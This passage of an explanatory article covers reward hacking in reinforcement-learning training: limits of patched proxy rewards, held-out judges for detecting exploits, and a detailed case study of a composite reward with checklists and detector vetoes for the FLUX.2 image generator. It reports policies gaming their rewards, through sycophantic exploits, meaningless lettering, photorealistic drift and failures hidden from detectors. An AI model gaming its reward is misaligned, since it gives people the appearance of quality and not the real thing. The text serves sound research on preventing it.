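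Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the HealthBench-Hard score late in training to slightly below the ordinary run's 28.2. A method that does the opposite of dropout, giving more weight to the criteria on which outputs differ most, scored 27.0.

### Can repairs ever be enough?

The policy maximises a single number, however many checks designers add. A scorer, its checks and an auditor together form one proxy reward, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to the whole as much as to any part. A policy can produce far more kinds of output than anyone can check in advance, and it tries more of them the longer it trains.

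The policy also gets more feedback than the people repairing the reward. It can receive a reward for any number of outputs, while they have only a limited number of human judgements about which outputs are really good. Training an attacker and a defender together does not remove this imbalance. A discriminator can learn from real reference examples, but there is no comparable set of examples for deciding whether an ambiguous output is an exploit. A model used to make that decision may be wrong in the same cases as the reward.

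This argument is right about unlimited optimisation, but real training runs end, so the practical risk depends on how often the policy produces an exploit and how much reward it then gets. Suppose a run produces 200,000 outputs and one in 10,000, or 20 in total, contains a certain exploit. If three checks each independently miss a tenth of these cases, only one output in ten million contains the exploit and passes all three. The run then has about a 2% chance of producing even one such output.

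This reply has limits, because by the same arithmetic a run fifty times as long would produce about one undetected case. If the three checks all miss the same cases, the second and third add nothing, and the original run would produce two undetected cases. Training might also make the exploit more common for other reasons.

The auditor experiment suggests that imperfect checks can be worth having. The auditor missed 8.6% of sycophantic exploits, yet sycophancy ended only 2.3 points above its starting level. Beigi and colleagues note that the auditor doesn't have to be perfect if genuine improvements reliably receive higher rewards than exploits. Many repairs also need no new information about what people want. For example, anyone could see that Python code is not a sports broadcast, but the rubric didn't check for this. The objection is more serious for outputs on which informed people would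 disagree.

### What to keep out of the reward

Training against a detector can teach a policy to commit the same failure in a form that the detector misses. If the detector flags fewer failures after training, either the failure has become rarer or the detector has stopped detecting it. Telling these apart requires evidence that the reward doesn't use.

One source is a judge from a different model family. Yang, Guo and colleagues had both their judges grade the policy every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. In the ordinary medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then fell. They treat this divergence in direction as the warning sign, rather than the size of the gap, because a consistently stricter judge would give lower scores throughout but would not make them fall. A judge whose errors change as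 the outputs change could still mislead. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for scoring every training output.

Designers can also hold back some of their checks. Li, Chen and colleagues settled on their categories of hacking and missed failures before comparing methods, and hid them from the model that revised the reward. A designer with ten checks might train on seven and use the other three only for testing, though nothing in the reward would then discourage the failures those three detect. The criteria that Rubric Dropout hides can't be used as held-out tests because they return to the reward at later steps.

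A held-out judge no longer provides independent evidence once a designer adds a check in response to its results or uses its scores to choose when to stop, since those decisions influence the model. The final test then needs a measure that no earlier decision relied on.

Human comparisons are the most direct evidence, but the benchmark results above come from model judges and automatic tests. People could compare outputs from the current policy and an earlier version without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons on separate prompts, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about five percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. Choosing the prompts on which the training reward has risen most would probably reveal more exploits, but the win rate would no longer describe typical outputs.

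## A complete composite reward for an image generator, part by part

Ban and colleagues, at Arena Intelligence and the University of California, Los Angeles, put most of these mechanisms into a single reward and collected public votes on the results through Arena, a site that Arena Intelligence runs. They trained FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter image generator from Black Forest Labs, in three stages. The Stage 1 reward adds a preference score to two checklists. For Stage 2, they studied the Stage 1 model's failures, wrote detectors for two recurring ones and trained a second model with those detectors as vetoes. Stage 3 averages the two models.

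### A preference model fitted to five million votes

After removing careless voters and poor prompts, Ban and colleagues had about five million Arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. They added a layer that outputs a single score to Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and fitted it to these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. During fitting, they slightly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of every image and added faint noise. This should make it harder for a policy to raise its score through such small changes.

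Fitting the preference model to more votes improved the generator. Ban and colleagues repeated Stage 1 with early versions of the preference model. The trained generator beat the original 53.7% of the time when the preference model had been fitted to 10,000 votes, 60.7% at 100,000, 61.1% at 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The fiftyfold increase from 100,000 votes to the full set added 3.5 points. The researchers also ran their experiments with the public scorer PickScore in place of their own model.

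Votes are a poor guide to whether an image contains everything the prompt requested. Someone choosing between two attractive pictures is unlikely to check every detail. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial generators on 310 long prompts with about 30 requirements each. Recraft-v4, which ranked 29th on Arena, came fourth on this test and met 79% of the requirements, while Hunyuan-image-3.0, which ranked 15th on Arena, met 61%.

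### Two checklists and a gate

The faithfulness checklist comes from *Arena-T2I Hard*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned each of 10,000 training prompts into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions for each image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

Some questions depend on others. One prompt asked for a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Three of its 16 questions are whether the image has skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If the judge finds no skulls, the other two questions automatically count as "no", so the image loses three sixteenths of the reward. Without this rule, a judge might give credit for tiny skulls after looking at some other tiny object. When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the rule, the resulting model won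 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it.

They also had a person answer 1,810 such questions about 100 images. Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier version of the judge, gave the right answer 91.9% of the time, or one or two errors in a list of 18. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked whether the questions matched the prompts.

A reward for including requested things encourages a generator to make them too obvious. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. A model trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a constraint checklist to assess whether the image respects the prompt's limits and has no prominent unrequested additions.

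Users often welcome additions, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each training prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to the 3,140 strict ones. A request for a spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. In a human audit of these labels, people disagreed with 20 of the 120 strict labels, so on about one strict prompt in six, the reward may penalise additions the user would have accepted. The classifier also missed 22 of the 122 prompts that people considered strict.

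### Two detectors from 205 failures

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best Stage 1 model and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. The first was garbled lettering, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt called for no text. The second was a drift towards photorealism. Given a prompt for a picture in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2 followed that style, but the trained model produced something closer to a photograph.

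The votes may explain the second failure. Arena analysed more than four million of its users' prompts and found that about 43% were for photorealistic and cinematic images, the largest category. A preference model fitted to votes on such prompts could easily learn to favour photographic detail in general.

Garbled lettering is visible in a single image, so its detector checks one image at a time and applies to every prompt. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the second detector has a judge compare the new image with one that the original FLUX.2 made from the same prompt and pick the more photorealistic. The judge compares them twice, with the order swapped, and only if the prompt calls for a non-photographic style. Like a KL penalty, the comparison limits drift from the starting model, but only in photorealism.

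If either detector reports a failure, the one-sided veto cancels any positive preference score. The checklist scores remain.

### One prompt through the whole reward

One user wanted a round, ultra-modern logo for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV, with a space and science theme and no background. The classifier labelled this prompt strict, so both checklists count. Both detectors apply because a logo isn't a photograph.

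The faithfulness checklist has eight questions, which cover whether the image is a logo and whether that logo has a visible name, a round shape, space elements, science elements, an ultra-modern look, a sophisticated look and an empty background. The constraint checklist has five, which cover the exact name, the round shape, the plain background, the logo style and the absence of unrequested objects or decoration.

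Ban and colleagues standardise each component over the whole batch of 1,152 images, rather than within each prompt's group as GDPO does, and then add the components with weights of 1. Suppose faithfulness averages 0.75 over the batch with a standard deviation of 0.25, and constraints average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows the reward calculation for three invented images; the real runs generated 24 images per prompt.

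| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraints | Preference plus faithfulness | Stage 1 total | Stage 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: logo on a starfield with planets | +1.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B: plain, correct logo | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C: correct logo in a ring of meaningless letters | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

On preference alone, A ranks first. Adding faithfulness puts C first, because A fails the question about the background. Adding the constraint checklist moves A to last, since it fails on both the background and the planets, but C still leads. B ranks first only after the veto removes C's 1.5 points for appeal.

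Because of the starfield, A loses 0.5 points on the faithfulness checklist and 1.0 on the constraints checklist. A requirement that appears on both lists counts twice, so equal weights on the components don't give every quality equal weight.

The training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, needs a weight between 0 and 1 for each image. Ban and colleagues subtract the mean total for the prompt, divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of totals across the batch, and compute

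$$\tilde r = \frac12 + \frac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\text{mean}}{5\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the weights are 0.58 for B, 0.47 for A and 0.46 for C. Training moves the generator towards images with weights above 0.5 and away from the others.

Standardising preference scores over the batch sets zero at the average across all prompts, so every image for a difficult prompt may score below zero. The veto cancels only positive scores, so it has no effect on these images, and one with garbled lettering can still rank first for that prompt.

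### Results against the original model

Ban and colleagues trained each version for 150 steps and tested it every 30 steps on 1,000 held-back Arena prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each image with one from the original FLUX.2, once in each order. A win in both orders counts as 1 and a split decision as one half. The researchers report the best of the five checkpoints, which GPT-5.4 also judged. A score of 0.5 in the table means no better than the original.

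| Training reward | Arena preference model, Gemini | Arena preference model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Stage 1 (constraints added) | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Stage 2 (vetoes added) | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
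| Stage 3 (average of the two models) | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

The faithfulness-only row repeats one run because that run used no preference model. Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and made the generator much worse. Training on preference alone left it roughly where it started overall, but its win rate on faithfulness fell below half and kept falling. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. DiffusionNFT's published mixture of existing rewards (PickScore, HPSv2, a caption-matching score, and checks on objects and lettering) reached only 0.290 with Gemini as judge.

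The benefit of the constraint checklist is less clear. Combined with the Arena preference model, it added 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge but only 0.4 with GPT-5.4. Combined with PickScore, it added 0.4 points with Gemini and 7.4 with GPT-5.4. The paper's text gives the gains under Gemini as 7.1 and 4.9 points, which doesn't match its table.

Gemini models also wrote the checklists, labelled the prompts and expanded the test prompts before generation, so GPT-5.4 is the more independent judge. The four versions in this table that combined the Arena preference model with faithfulness did about equally well under GPT-5.4, between 0.557 and 0.572. Human votes provide some support for the Gemini judge. Ban, Xie and colleagues collected 1,899 votes comparing their Stable Diffusion model with six others, and people favoured the same model as an earlier Gemini judge in all six pairings.

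Choosing the best of five checkpoints on the test prompts inflates the scores. With 95% intervals of about ±2.5 points under Gemini, picking the highest of five equally good checkpoints with independent errors would overstate the win rate by about 1.5 points. Ban and colleagues also tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 prompts from a public benchmark. Stages 1 and 2 both scored 0.563, Stage 3 scored 0.601, and preference with faithfulness scored 0.556. The order was the same as on the test prompts, but the gains were smaller, which Ban and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's simpler prompts.

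### What the veto changed

The next table compares pairs of training runs that differ in one design choice. Each cell gives the first option's win rate, then the second's.

| Choice | Arena preference model, Gemini | Arena preference model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on all prompts, or only strict ones | 0.605, 0.642 | 0.556, 0.562 | 0.520, 0.581 | 0.499, 0.611 |
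| Detectors on all prompts, or only relevant ones | 0.559, 0.635 | 0.500, 0.567 | 0.570, 0.571 | 0.552, 0.585 |
| Detectors as an added score, or as a veto | 0.526, 0.635 | 0.473, 0.567 | 0.419, 0.571 | 0.411, 0.585 |

The study's most consistent result was that the veto beat the added score, by 9 to 17 points under both judges and with both preference models. On the outside prompts, the veto reached 0.563, compared with 0.467 for the added score.

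This comparison is better evidence against adding the detectors as a score than for using them as a veto. Stage 1, which had no detectors, scored 0.642 with the Arena preference model, slightly above the veto's 0.635. With PickScore, Stage 1 was ahead under both judges. Adding the detectors as a score lowered the result by nearly 12 points compared with leaving them out, while using them as a veto hardly lowered it.

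Ban and colleagues argue that rewarding a clean detector result gives the policy something new to exploit. The component's scale is another possible explanation. If they standardised this component like the others and the detectors flagged 5% of images, each flagged image would get −4.4 and each clean one +0.23. A false alarm would then outweigh almost anything else about the image. They did not test either explanation.

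The gate on the detectors matters too. With the Arena preference model, removing the gate lowered performance by about seven points under both judges. Applying the constraint checklist to every prompt also made results worse. In one published example, it removed unwanted decoration but left a blank white background.

Stages 1 and 2 had nearly the same overall win rate but often lost on different prompts. Stage 1 clearly lost to the original model on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and Stage 2, the veto run, on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. The reasons for their wins also differed. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of Stage 2's wins and 3% of Stage 1's, and faithfulness accounted for 16% of Stage 2's and 9% of Stage 1's. Stage 1 did particularly well on composition and style.

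Some of this difference is probably chance, because Ban and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. Two Stage 1 runs with different seeds would also lose on different prompts. The change in lettering is stronger evidence because the veto targeted that kind of failure. Even so, Ban and colleagues report reasons for wins, not how often garbled lettering or unwanted photorealism occurred before and after the veto.

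### Averaging the two models

In stage 3, Ban and colleagues used these differences by averaging the two models' parameters with equal weights, much as in *Rewarded Soups*. The averaged model had the highest win rate in all four columns of the results table.

Averaging often helps even when both models come from one run, so Ban and colleagues also averaged two checkpoints of Stage 2. With the Arena preference model, that average scored 0.644 under Gemini, only 1.6 points below Stage 3. With PickScore it scored 0.561, and averaging across stages scored 6.5 points higher. Combining different rewards therefore seems to help more than ordinary averaging does, though most of the evidence comes from PickScore. Since the two models were more useful together than either was alone, a designer could use this result without deciding whether the veto was worth having.

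### A generator with less room to improve

Ban and colleagues repeated Stage 1 on Ideogram 4, a 9.3-billion-parameter generator that already renders text well. Training damaged this ability, so they added a lettering score to every run. A vision-language model transcribes the image without seeing the prompt, which stops it from reading the intended words into malformed letters. Each requested phrase then earns

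$$0.5 \times \text{exact match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{share of words found}$$

If the requested text is OPEN LATE and the image shows OPEN LATTE, one of the two words is correct but the phrase is not an exact match. The phrase scores 0.27 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.10 for the correct word, for a total of 0.37.

| Training reward, with lettering score | Arena preference model, Gemini | Arena preference model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
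|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.401 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.451 |
| Stage 1 | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

The Arena preference model alone left FLUX.2 at 0.507 but lowered Ideogram 4 to 0.266. A preference score that does little harm to one generator can badly damage a stronger one. In the middle row, the two judges disagree about whether training helped, and their verdicts swap between the two preference models. Only the full Stage 1 reward beat the original under both judges with both preference models, and its lead with PickScore was small. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in this model, so they skipped Stages 2 and 3.

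### Ratings from people

Arena's users then compared the trained models with those of other companies, without knowing which was which. Arena converts these votes into Elo ratings, where a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

| Model | Original | Stage 1 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1190.3 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | – |

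FLUX.2 gained 69 points, with a margin of error of roughly 19, so people did prefer the trained model. The gain implies a preference rate of 60%, which falls between Gemini's 66% and GPT-5.4's 57%. The 12-point difference between Stages 1 and 3 is within the margin of error. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, enough to lead the open models on Arena's list of 4 September 2026.

The size of the FLUX.2 gain depends on the baseline rating. Ban and colleagues ran the original model with the same settings as the trained ones, and it rated 1132.8. Arena's (2026) public list of 5 June had an open Black Forest Labs model at 1150 ± 5, and CodeSOTA, a site that republishes the ratings, gives 1150 for FLUX.2 [dev]. With 1150 as the baseline, the gain would be 52 points. The 1132.8 baseline is fairer because the settings match, but it is less precise.

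Ban and colleagues report no live ratings for the preference-only model, the Stage 2 model or the version with detectors as an added score. So the public votes support only the recipe as a whole, and all the evidence for its individual parts comes from model judges.

Arena also supplied the training votes, the training prompts and the final ratings, and a result like this draws attention to its leaderboard. Blind voting makes favouritism difficult, but the preference model learned the tastes of the same group of users who later judged the images, so other people might see a smaller improvement. Ban and colleagues also trained with PickScore on 1,000 prompts that they plan to release, so outsiders could check part of the work without Arena's votes. In that version, with Gemini as the judge, the win rates were 0.566 for Stage 1, 0.584 for Stage 2 and 0.615 for the averaged model. With GPT-5.4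 as the judge, they were 0.555, 0.510 and 0.604.
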